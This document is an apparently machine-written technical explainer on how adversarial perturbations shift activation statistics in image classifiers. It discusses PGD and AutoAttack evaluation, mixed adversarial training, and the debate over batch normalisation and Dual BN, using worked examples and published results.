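# How Adversarial Inputs Shift Activation Statistics in Deep Networks, and What This Means for Normalisation and Robustness

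## Adversarial training and normalisation layers

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. An adversarial input is a clean input (an unmodified example from the dataset) plus a small perturbation, usually too faint for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses to raise the network's loss. The loss measures how wrong the scores are. Normalisation layers bring the network's intermediate values, called activations, to a standard mean and variance. Engineers adopted these layers to make training faster and more stable, without considering attacks. As a perturbation passes through the network, however, it changes the means and variances that the layers work with.

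### Adversarial inputs and the perturbation budget

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a formal definition. Let $g$ be a classifier with $K$ scores and $x$ an input that it correctly assigns to class $c$. A valid image $z$ is adversarial for $g$ at $x$ if

$$\arg\max_{k} g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,z) \le \epsilon .$$

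Here $d$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The usual distance is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets all pixel values change at once, each by up to eight levels in either direction on the 0 to 255 scale.

Budgets differ between papers. The usual budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, is 8/255. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and budgets for it vary. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) uses 4/255, while *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) uses 16/255, which lets the attacker change each pixel by up to four times as much.

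The definition of "adversarial input" requires the attack to succeed, but in accounts of adversarial training the term covers any input the attack returns, whether or not the network gets it wrong.

### PGD, and why AutoAttack can contradict it

The attacker's problem is to maximise the loss over all perturbations within the budget. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network of realistic size, so practical attacks approximate. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both attack and defence. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

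$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\!\left(x^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_{x} L(f(x^{t};\theta),y)\right)\right),$$

where $f$ is the network, $\theta$ its parameters, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size. Each pass through the loop does two things:

- The gradient step computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, keeps only the sign, and moves every value by $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss.
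- The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ takes any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the clean input and puts it back on the edge of the permitted range. It also keeps the image valid.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a perturbation budget of 8, on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and tested with up to twenty steps. Their robust network's accuracy was 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven PGD steps (PGD-7) and 45.8% against twenty (PGD-20).

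An attack can also be targeted, meaning the attacker picks a wrong class and pushes the network towards it. Xie and Yuille evaluate with targeted attacks, choosing the class at random from the thousand classes. Rebuffi and colleagues use untargeted attacks, which succeed if they cause any error and are harder to withstand.

Croce and Hein found networks on which PGD, as people commonly run it, badly overstates robustness. Mądry and colleagues had conjectured that a network which resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. Their evidence came from other networks, where they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses lay close together.

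Part of the trouble is the fixed step size. The loss climbs for a few iterations and then levels off, so a large number of steps is no proof of a strong attack. The rest lies in the cross-entropy loss. Write $z_i$ for the score of class $i$ and $p_i$ for the probability that the network derives from it. The gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

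If the network is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0. All the coefficients are then close to zero, and finite-precision arithmetic can round the gradient to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the evaluation counts the input as safe. Multiplying all scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein divided the scores of a published CIFAR-10 defence by a constant, which restored the gradients and made PGD's estimate of the defence's robustness much more accurate.

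Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which adapts its step size to the progress of the optimisation.
- Auto-PGD on a loss that divides the gap between the correct score and a competing one by another difference of scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.
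- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic models from published defences. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, but a model by Pang and colleagues fell from 31.4% to zero. The Pang model's accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and zero under Auto-PGD with the rescaling-proof loss. A robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the budget.

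### Two training losses

Adversarial training produces adversarial inputs during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Adversarial-only training, the form that Mądry and colleagues proposed, minimises

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta;\theta),y)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates anew for each mini-batch, the small group of examples used in one optimiser step. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which holds the perturbed images fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and updates them. The network trains only on perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model classified 87.3% of clean test inputs correctly, compared with 95.2% for the paper's wide network under standard training.

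Mixed training keeps the clean inputs in the loss. In the notation of Rebuffi and colleagues, who trace the idea to Goodfellow and colleagues in 2015, it minimises the average over the training data of

$$\alpha\, L(f(x;\theta),y) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta;\theta),y).$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives standard training on clean inputs, and $\alpha = 0$ gives adversarial-only training. Most of the experiments in the dispute use $\alpha = 0.5$. Some papers put the weight on the adversarial loss instead. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses $\lambda$ for this weight, so its $\lambda$ equals $1-\alpha$.

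With ordinary batch normalisation, mixed training can fail to give the expected compromise between the two accuracies, and a weak attack can hide the failure. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with the mixed loss at a budget of 8/255. The network kept 49.75% accuracy under PGD-10 but 7.03% under AutoAttack. Much of the literature on normalisation and robustness disagrees about why this happens.

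### Batch normalisation

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which applies a bank of filters. The output of one filter is a channel: a grid of activations, one for each position in the image. For a mini-batch of $N$ images and a grid of $H \times W$ positions, a channel holds $m = NHW$ activations $x_1,\dots,x_m$. Batch normalisation (BN), which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced, computes for each channel

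$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i-\mu)^2,$$

$$y_i = \gamma\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\kappa}} + \beta .$$

The layer subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by the scale $\gamma$ and adds the offset $\beta$. The tiny constant $\kappa$ prevents division by zero. If a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 4, an activation of 10 is two standard deviations above the mean, so it normalises to 2. With a scale of 3 and an offset of 1, the layer then outputs 7.

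Ioffe and Szegedy added the scale and offset because normalising alone would restrict what the layer can represent. If the original activations turn out to be best, the network can recover them by setting $\gamma$ to the standard deviation and $\beta$ to the mean.

BN uses four numbers per channel. The mean and variance are estimated from the batch and depend on its inputs and the weights of the earlier layers; the optimiser never sets them directly. The scale and offset are trained by gradient descent to lower the loss, like any other weight. Replacing a batch of clean inputs with adversarial ones therefore changes the mean and variance immediately, while the scale and offset stay the same unless the network is trained further. Many papers call the mean and variance "normalisation statistics" and the scale and offset "affine parameters".

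The statistics are also noisy because they are estimates. *Group Normalization* (Wu and He, 2018) reports that cutting the batch from 32 images per processor to 2 raised the ImageNet error of a 50-layer network with BN from 23.6% to 34.7%.

The two pairs can nevertheless stand in for each other to some degree, and this is what makes the dispute hard to settle. Take a layer with fixed mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and replace these with other values $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$. The output stays exactly the same if the scale and offset become

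$$\gamma' = \gamma\,\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}, \qquad \beta' = \beta + \gamma\,\frac{\mu'-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Once the statistics are fixed, a network with one shared set of them and two sets of scales and offsets can reproduce whatever a network with two sets of statistics does. The converse fails in general because the data determine the statistics, so they can't be chosen freely. Dual BN gives clean and adversarial inputs separate BN layers, which changes both the statistics and the scales and offsets, so a gain in robustness could come from either change.

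### Batch statistics and running statistics

During training, BN normalises with batch statistics, the mean and variance of the current mini-batch. The output for one image therefore depends on which other images happen to share its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy considered this useful in training and undesirable afterwards, when the output should depend on the input alone. At test time the layer switches to running statistics, averages of the batch statistics that it has stored along the way. A common update rule for the mean is

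$$\hat\mu \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\hat\mu + \tau\,\mu,$$

with a small $\tau$, and the variance has a rule of the same form. With the statistics frozen, BN is a fixed linear map on each channel. It no longer standardises what comes in. If an attack raises the mean of a channel by some amount, that amount passes through, multiplied by $\gamma/\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2+\kappa}$.

*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) points out that this switch assumes training and test inputs come from the same distribution, which adversarial noise violates. After standard training, the running statistics describe clean inputs, so adversarial inputs don't match them; after adversarial-only training, the reverse is true. Mixed training with a single set of BN layers stores averages over both kinds of input, which may match neither.

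### Layer, group and instance normalisation

Other normalisation layers use the same formula and average over different sets of activations. Wu and He set them side by side:

- Layer normalisation takes one image at a time and averages over all its channels and positions.
- Instance normalisation takes one image and one channel, and averages over positions only.
- Group normalisation takes one image and a group of channels, and averages over the positions in that group. With a single group it is layer normalisation; with one channel per group it is instance normalisation.

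Like BN, these layers all learn a scale and an offset for each channel, but they normalise each image separately and don't need running statistics. They are a useful control because clean and adversarial inputs cannot affect each other's statistics.

### The three positions

Xie and Yuille argue that clean and adversarial inputs come from two domains with different activation statistics. In their view, a single BN layer cannot estimate these statistics well from a mixture, so each kind of input needs its own BN layers.

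Rebuffi and colleagues, and later Zhang and colleagues, argue that mixed training mainly needs separate trainable parameters, such as the scale and offset, for clean and adversarial inputs, and can work with shared statistics.

*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva et al., 2019) argues that batch normalisation itself makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial inputs, even without adversarial training.

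The first disagreement is about the size of the shift. Xie and Yuille infer a large shift from the running statistics of separate BN layers for clean and adversarial inputs. Zhang and colleagues object that those layers also had different scales and offsets, which change the activations in later layers, and that the gap is much smaller when both kinds of input pass through the same parameters.

Xie and Yuille also disagree with Rebuffi and colleagues about whether mixed statistics cause the damage. If mixed statistics are the cause, group normalisation should avoid the damage. Xie and Yuille report that it does, but Rebuffi and colleagues find that group normalisation retains robustness only with separate scales and offsets. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their stronger, untargeted attack.

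Researchers still disagree about whether BN itself is a problem and why robust models lose clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues remove BN, which would fit the view of Galloway and colleagues, but they do so because of the mixture problem that Xie and Yuille described. Zhang and colleagues instead regard clean accuracy and robustness as two tasks that compete for the same weights. If they are right, better normalisation statistics alone would not recover the lost accuracy.

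## How a perturbation changes the mean and variance of activations

### One linear unit

At each position in an image, a convolutional filter multiplies the pixel values $x$ in its window by weights $w$ and adds up the products to give $w^\top x$. Because this operation is linear, adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the pixels changes the activation by $w^\top\delta$, regardless of $x$.

Within a budget of $\epsilon$, the largest increase comes from changing each pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign:

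$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w^\top\delta = \epsilon\sum_i |w_i| .$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that, for weights of a given average size, this sum grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the limit on the change to each input stays fixed. Many changes too small to notice can therefore add up to a large one.

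Random noise of the same size adds up much more slowly. If each pixel value independently goes up or down by $\epsilon$ with equal probability, the products $w_i\delta_i$ largely cancel. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$.

For example, a filter that covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colours has 147 weights. If each has size 0.05, the absolute weights sum to 7.35, so a perturbation with a budget of 8/255 can change the filter's output by at most about 0.23. A perturbation of the same size with random signs typically changes the output by about 0.019, which is smaller by a factor of the square root of 147, or about 12.

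In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that the same square root applies to a whole linear classifier. With $d$ inputs, noise in a random direction must be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the prediction. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the practical effect on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where their network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial inputs produced by a single gradient step. Training on random-sign noise of the same size left the error at 86.2%, whereas training with adversarial inputs reduced it to 17.9%.

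*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) disputes that the number of inputs explains adversarial vulnerability, arguing that adversarial inputs exist when the classification boundary lies close to the data, whatever the dimension. Similar caution applies to activations, because a change of 0.23 is large or small only relative to the spread of the clean activations, which can also grow with the number of inputs. Suppose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25. If they vary independently, the clean activations of the filter above have a standard deviation of about 0.15, and the worst-case change is 1.5 times that. If all the pixels in the window brighten and darken together and all the weights are positive, the standard deviation is about 1.84, and the same change is only an eighth of it.

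### Many positions and many channels

A perturbation cannot be worst-case for every channel at once, because the worst-case pattern of signs depends on the filter. Suppose a second filter also has 147 weights of size 0.05, and a fraction $a$ of them have the same sign as the corresponding weights in the first filter. The perturbation that moves the first channel by 0.23 then moves the second by $0.23\,(2a-1)$. The second channel moves half as much as the first when three quarters of the signs agree, and hardly moves when about half agree.

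Trained filters probably overlap little in this way. *Normalization Propagation* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier findings that useful filters for real data are "roughly incoherent", meaning their weight vectors are close to perpendicular. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about the output layer, where one perturbation usually cannot align with the weight vectors of all the classes.

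There is a conflict even within a single channel. The filter slides across the image, so each pixel falls in many overlapping windows and meets a different weight in each. Raising the pixel may increase the activation at one position and reduce it at the next. For the mean of a first-layer channel, the outcome is simple. If the filter moves one pixel at a time, then apart from effects at the image borders,

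$$\text{change in the channel's mean} = \sum_{c} W_c\,\bar\delta_c ,$$

where $W_c$ is the sum of the filter's weights for colour $c$ and $\bar\delta_c$ is the average perturbation in that colour over the image. A filter with only positive weights of 0.05 reaches the full 0.23 if the attacker brightens every pixel by 8/255. An edge detector, whose positive and negative weights sum to zero in each colour, keeps exactly the same mean under any perturbation. Its individual activations can still change a good deal, and so can their variance.

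An attacker does not normally target a particular channel. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which combines the effects of all the channels, so most channels shift less than they would if the attack targeted them alone.

### From single activations to a population

Normalisation layers work with averages over many activations. Let $h$ be the clean activation of a channel at a random image and position, and let $d$ be the change that the attack causes there. The adversarial activation is $h+d$, and

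$$\mathbb{E}[h+d] = \mathbb{E}[h] + \mathbb{E}[d],$$
$$\mathrm{Var}(h+d) = \mathrm{Var}(h) + \mathrm{Var}(d) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,d).$$

The mean activation moves by the average change across the images. If the attack raises the activation on half the images and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, the average change is zero, so the mean does not move, however large the individual changes are.

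Trained networks show a class-dependent pattern that favours such cancellation. *CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared clean and adversarial inputs at the layer before the output of an 18-layer network trained normally on CIFAR-10. Clean inputs strongly activated the channels that count towards the correct class, while adversarial inputs tended to amplify the channels that count against it. A channel that counts towards "automobile" may well count against "cat", so an attack can lower its average activation over pictures of automobiles and raise it over pictures of cats. In a batch with both classes, these changes partly offset each other. The paper plotted classes separately, so its results do not show how much of the change remains after averaging over all ten classes.

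The variance depends on how the change relates to the clean activation. If the two are uncorrelated, the covariance term disappears and the variance must rise by $\mathrm{Var}(d)$. The variance falls only if the attack tends to push high activations down and low ones up. With $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_d$ for the standard deviations of $h$ and $d$, and $\rho$ for the correlation between them, it falls when

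$$\rho < -\frac{\sigma_d}{2\sigma_h}.$$

For example, let the clean variance be 1 and the standard deviation of the change 0.5. The adversarial variance is 1.25 if the correlation is zero, 1.75 if it is 0.5, and 0.75 if it is −0.5. An attack may produce a negative correlation, because weakening features that are strongly present and creating ones that are absent both help it succeed. Larger variance under attack is therefore likely when the changes resemble independent noise, but it is not guaranteed.

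### Through a ReLU and into deeper layers

Most of the networks in this dispute apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU) after each normalisation layer. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The attack's change to an activation therefore passes through in full if the activation is positive both before and after the attack, and disappears if it is negative both times.

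The ReLU can turn a change in variance into a change in mean because it keeps upward changes but cuts off most downward ones. Arpit and colleagues show that if an activation follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its mean after the ReLU is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.40, and its variance is $\tfrac12(1-1/\pi)$, about 0.34. If an attack leaves the mean before the ReLU at zero but raises the standard deviation to 1.5, the mean after the ReLU rises to 0.60 and the variance to 0.77.

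The next layer then forms weighted sums of these outputs. If $v$ is the vector of weights for one activation and $\Delta$ is the vector of changes in its inputs, the activation changes by $v^\top\Delta$. Since the weights have both signs, a general rise in the inputs can raise or lower the mean of a channel in the next layer. The input changes all come from the same perturbation, so they can add up instead of cancelling. For example, suppose 64 inputs each change by 0.1 and every weight has size 0.1. The activation moves by 0.64 if the changes all line up with the signs of the weights, but typically by only 0.08 if their signs are random. A gradient attack computes its perturbation using the gradient through all the layers, so it favours changes that line up where they affect the loss.

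In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) attacked a 50-layer ImageNet network with PGD, using a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, and displayed channels from the middle of the network. On a clean picture of a digital clock, the strong activations lay mainly on the meaningful parts of the image. On the adversarial version, which the network classified as a space heater, activations also appeared across irrelevant regions. Other images looked similar, and Xie and colleagues described the pattern as noise in the features. *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022) later reported noisy features in an 18-layer network under PGD.

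Xie and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence is weak. The noise is easy to see but hard to measure, because changing the architecture or training alters the size and distribution of all the features, so noise levels are difficult to compare between models. They did show that suppressing the noise helps. Adding denoising blocks to a 152-layer network under adversarial-only training raised its accuracy against a ten-step targeted PGD attack from 52.5% to 55.7%. Even blocks that only average neighbouring activations improved robustness. Averaging reduces a channel's variance and leaves its mean almost unchanged, but the blocks also contain trainable layers, so the gain cannot be attributed to lower variance alone.

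Xie and colleagues also state that the perturbation grows as it moves through the network. One of the works they cite for this, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017), measured the relative perturbation at layer $l$,

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x') - f_l(x)\|_1}{\|f_l(x)\|_1},$$

where $f_l$ gives the activations of the layer, $x$ is the clean image and $x'$ the perturbed one. A network that Liao and colleagues had trained to remove adversarial noise cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164 at a budget of 16. The classifier's accuracy nevertheless went from 14.4% to 13.8%. Over 30 images, the remaining perturbation grew from layer to layer, and by the top it was far larger than that from random noise and close to that from the original attack.

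Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, followed 1,000 images through five networks and found a different pattern. The distance between clean and adversarial activations, divided by the number of activations, stayed small in all the convolutional layers and jumped at the final layer. The angle between the two sets of activations changed earlier, rising steadily in three networks and unevenly in the other two.

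The two results are less contradictory than they look. Liao and colleagues divide by the size of the clean activations, so a small absolute change counts as large in a layer where activations are small. Yoon and colleagues don't divide by activation size. They also computed their attacks on a separate 18-layer network, and some of these attacks did little harm. One left all five networks with over 93% accuracy on the perturbed images. Whether the change appears to grow through the network therefore depends on the measure and the attack. Both measures compare each image with its own adversarial version, so neither gives the shift in a channel's mean or variance. Changes that are large for each image can cancel over a batch.

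### What batch normalisation does with the shift

A mini-batch that contains both kinds of input has statistics of its own. Let the clean activations of a channel have mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$, let the adversarial ones have $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a^2$, and let $q$ be the adversarial share of the batch. Then

$$\mu_{\text{mix}} = (1-q)\,\mu_c + q\,\mu_a,$$
$$\sigma^2_{\text{mix}} = (1-q)\,\sigma_c^2 + q\,\sigma_a^2 + q(1-q)(\mu_a-\mu_c)^2 .$$

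The last term is the variance that comes from the distance between the two means. It is largest when the shares are equal.

To see the effect, suppose that the clean activations have mean 0 and variance 1, and the adversarial ones mean 0.5 and variance 2.25. These numbers are an illustration, not measurements. An equal mixture has mean 0.25 and variance $0.5 + 1.125 + 0.0625 = 1.6875$. With the scale at 1 and the offset at 0, BN gives the following results:

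| Statistics that BN uses | Clean activations afterwards | Adversarial activations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 0.5, variance 2.25 |
| Adversarial | mean −0.33, variance 0.44 | mean 0, variance 1 |
| Mixture | mean −0.19, variance 0.59 | mean 0.19, variance 1.33 |
| Separate for each kind | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 1 |

The first row is the test-time mismatch that *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* describes, and the second is its counterpart after adversarial-only training.

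Under mixture statistics, the batch as a whole has mean 0 and variance 1, but the clean activations have a lower mean and variance, and the adversarial activations have a higher mean and variance. If the clean activations follow a normal distribution, their mean after the ReLU is 0.22, compared with 0.40 under clean statistics. The adversarial variance is still 2.25 times the clean variance, because normalisation subtracts the same number from both kinds of activation and divides both by the same number. The scale and offset also leave this ratio unchanged as long as both kinds of input share them.

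Normalising clean and adversarial activations with separate statistics removes the difference in mean and variance but does not undo the attack. If the change $d$ in this example is uncorrelated with the clean activation, the correlation between an image's clean and adversarial activations is $1/1.5$, or about 0.67, and separate normalisation does not change it. After normalisation, the two activations of the same image still typically differ by about 0.8 standard deviations. Normalisation would restore the clean values only if every adversarial activation were the same increasing linear function of its clean counterpart.

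Galloway and colleagues argue that fixing the mean and variance of each unit suppresses whatever information they carried, and that the scale and offset cannot recover it. If a channel's mean differs between two batches for a reason that matters to classification, BN with batch statistics removes that difference along with the effect of any attack.

### A damaging change that leaves the moments alone

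Cancellation can be complete. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves a trade-off between accuracy and robustness using a simple model in which many features are each weakly correlated with the label. A version with 100 features, again with illustrative numbers, shows what batch statistics can miss.

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Given the label, let each of 100 features independently follow a normal distribution with mean $0.3y$ and variance 1. A single feature predicts the label poorly, but a classifier can average all 100 and predict the sign of the average. The average has mean $0.3y$ and standard deviation 0.1, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and the classifier is right about 99.9% of the time.

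If the attacker adds $-0.6y$ to every feature, each feature's mean becomes $-0.3y$. The average then lies three standard deviations on the wrong side, and the classifier is right about 0.1% of the time.

Over the whole population, however, each feature has mean 0 and variance $1 + 0.3^2 = 1.09$ both before and after the attack. The change in the feature has variance 0.36 and covariance $-0.18$ with the clean feature, so the variance after the attack is $1.09 + 0.36 + 2(-0.18) = 1.09$. BN would therefore compute the same statistics for a large clean batch and a large adversarial one, and separate BN layers for clean and adversarial inputs would store identical numbers.

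The attack only swaps the feature distributions of the positive and negative examples. The joint distribution of all 100 features is unchanged, including the correlations between them, so no statistic that ignores the labels could reveal the attack. Statistics computed for each class would reveal it, since the mean for positive examples moves from 0.3 to −0.3.

The construction does not need a perturbation as large as 0.6, which is more than half of a feature's standard deviation. With 10,000 features, means of $0.03y$ and a perturbation of $-0.06y$ give the same two accuracies.

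A perturbation can also shift the batch means without reducing accuracy. If the attacker instead adds 0.6 to fifty of the features and subtracts 0.6 from the other fifty, whatever the label, every feature's mean moves by 0.6, but the average across features doesn't change and the classifier stays at 99.9% accuracy. A shift in batch moments is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack to succeed.

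Real attacks do not achieve the perfect exchange of classes in this example. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016) projected one layer's activations onto the directions in which normal inputs vary. Adversarial inputs were indistinguishable from normal ones along the two directions with the most variation, but some lay much further from the mean along certain directions with very little. An attack on a trained network can therefore change activations without disturbing their dominant pattern, so the size of the shift in each channel's input to BN has to be measured.

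## The case for separate statistics for clean and adversarial inputs

### The two-domain hypothesis

With ordinary BN, adding clean inputs to adversarial training (mixed training) can make the network much less robust. Xie and Yuille explain this with their two-domain hypothesis, that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions. If half the batch comes from each distribution, the batch mean and variance fit neither half, and Xie and Yuille argue that the network then fails to learn one representation that serves both.

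Two earlier findings supported the view that clean and adversarial images come from separate domains. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* had shown that adversarial images produce noisier features. Several groups had also built detectors that tell adversarial images from clean ones, which would be impossible if the two distributions were identical.

Newer work on detection supports this premise. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a reference set of clean images with a batch of incoming ones, using features from the layer before the output. Its test combines measurements of how widely the features spread and how they respond to added random noise. At a budget of 4/255, it recognised adversarial batches of only ten images almost every time. A standard test that mainly compares average features did worse, and its values for clean and adversarial batches largely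 overlapped even though the variances clearly differed.

This variance describes the spread of whole feature vectors after a further transformation, so it differs from the per-channel variance that a BN layer computes. Zhou and colleagues also note that a harmless change in the images can trigger their test. Two sets of images can therefore come from different distributions without causing problems for BN.

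The hypothesis depends on a stronger claim, that mixing clean and adversarial inputs in BN causes the loss of robustness. If so, any change that stops the mixing should restore robustness, even with clean images still in the training data. Xie and Yuille tested two such changes: Dual BN, and group normalisation, which averages only within a single image.

### Mixed training on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille trained a 152-layer residual network (ResNet-152) on ImageNet for 110 epochs, with 4,096 images per batch. They generated the training attacks with targeted PGD, using 30 steps of size 1 and a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Each attack started from the clean image with probability 0.2 and otherwise from a random point within the budget. For testing, they used the same budget and step size but up to 2,000 steps.

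| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10 (%) | PGD-100 (%) | PGD-2000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, one BN | 78.0 | 56.2 | 35.6 | 20.9 |
| Mixed, one BN, logit pairing | 73.5 | 48.8 | 34.1 | 23.0 |
| Adversarial-only, one BN | 62.3 | 52.5 | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| Mixed, Dual BN, adversarial branch | 64.4 | 51.8 | 40.9 | 38.3 |
| Mixed, group normalisation | 67.5 | 52.1 | 41.9 | 39.0 |

Logit pairing adds a loss term that pushes the network to give a clean image and its adversarial version similar scores. It raised robust accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, while removing clean images from training raised it by 18.3.

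The ranking by robust accuracy reverses as the attack gets longer. Against ten attack steps, mixed training with one BN has the highest robust accuracy in the table, and its clean accuracy is within a point of the 78.9% from standard training. Between 500 and 2,000 steps, the network with one BN loses another 5.7 points of robust accuracy, while the one from adversarial-only training loses 0.4.

The strength of the training attack matters in a similar way. Xie and Yuille repeated the training with ten attack steps and then with five, making each step larger. For mixed training with one BN, accuracy against PGD-2000 fell from 20.9% to 3.2% with ten steps and to zero with five. Adversarial-only training still reached 36.8% with ten steps and 35.9% with five, and Dual BN reached 32.8% and 31.2%.

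The network with one BN therefore learns to resist attacks with about as many steps as those it trains on, and fails against longer ones. Poor statistics might cause this, but they would not explain why the damage appears only when the attacker takes more steps. Alternatively, the network might learn to slow the attack down, for example by making its gradients less useful to the attacker, without becoming much harder to fool.

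Xie and Yuille also removed the clean images in stages while keeping all the adversarial ones:

| Share of clean images kept | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-2000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0 | 20.9 |
| 80% | 77.4 | 20.3 |
| 60% | 75.5 | 15.3 |
| 40% | 73.9 | 29.1 |
| 20% | 68.0 | 32.1 |
| 0% | 62.3 | 39.2 |

They describe this as evidence that removing clean images helps, which is true of the larger cuts. But robustness first drops, and is lowest when 60% of the clean images remain. The mixture formula does not explain this dip, since the extra variance from the distance between the two means shrinks steadily as the clean share falls. Only one result is reported per setting, so the dip may be chance variation between training runs.

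Removing clean images is a weak test of the hypothesis because it changes the training goal as well as the statistics. A network that no longer has to classify clean images can use all its capacity on adversarial ones. The experiments with Dual BN and group normalisation are more informative because they keep the clean images.

### Dual BN, step by step

Dual BN first appeared in Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, as part of a training method called AdvProp. The purpose there was to raise clean accuracy. Each normalisation layer has a main BN for clean inputs and an auxiliary BN for adversarial ones, and all other layers are shared. One training step goes as follows:

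1. Take a mini-batch of clean images with their labels.
2. Attack the network with the auxiliary BNs switched on, to produce an adversarial version of each image.
3. Pass the clean mini-batch through the network with the main BNs and compute its loss.
4. Pass the adversarial mini-batch through the same network with the auxiliary BNs and compute its loss.
5. Add the two losses and update all the trainable parameters.

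The routing in steps 3 and 4 keeps the statistics separate, so the main BNs compute their averages only from clean images and the auxiliary BNs only from adversarial images. The convolutional filters receive gradients from both losses, while each scale and offset receives gradients only from the loss of its own branch.

The extra layers are cheap. For EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, they add about 0.5% to the number of parameters.

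In Xie and Yuille's experiments, the adversarial branch reached 38.3% accuracy against PGD-2000, within a percentage point of adversarial-only training. The clean branch classified 79.3% of clean images correctly, slightly more than standard training. Since the two branches share every convolutional filter, the same filters can evidently support either a robust or an accurate classifier.

### Nobody labels the inputs at test time

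The training code generates the adversarial images, so it can send them to their own branch. At test time, images aren't marked as clean or adversarial, so someone has to choose which branch to use. AdvProp discards the auxiliary BNs and always uses the main ones, which suits its goal of clean accuracy. Xie and Yuille tested each branch separately.

The 79.3% and the 38.3% therefore come from two different classifiers. A user who wants robustness must run the adversarial branch on every input and accept its 64.4% accuracy on clean images, which is only 2.1 points better than adversarial-only training.

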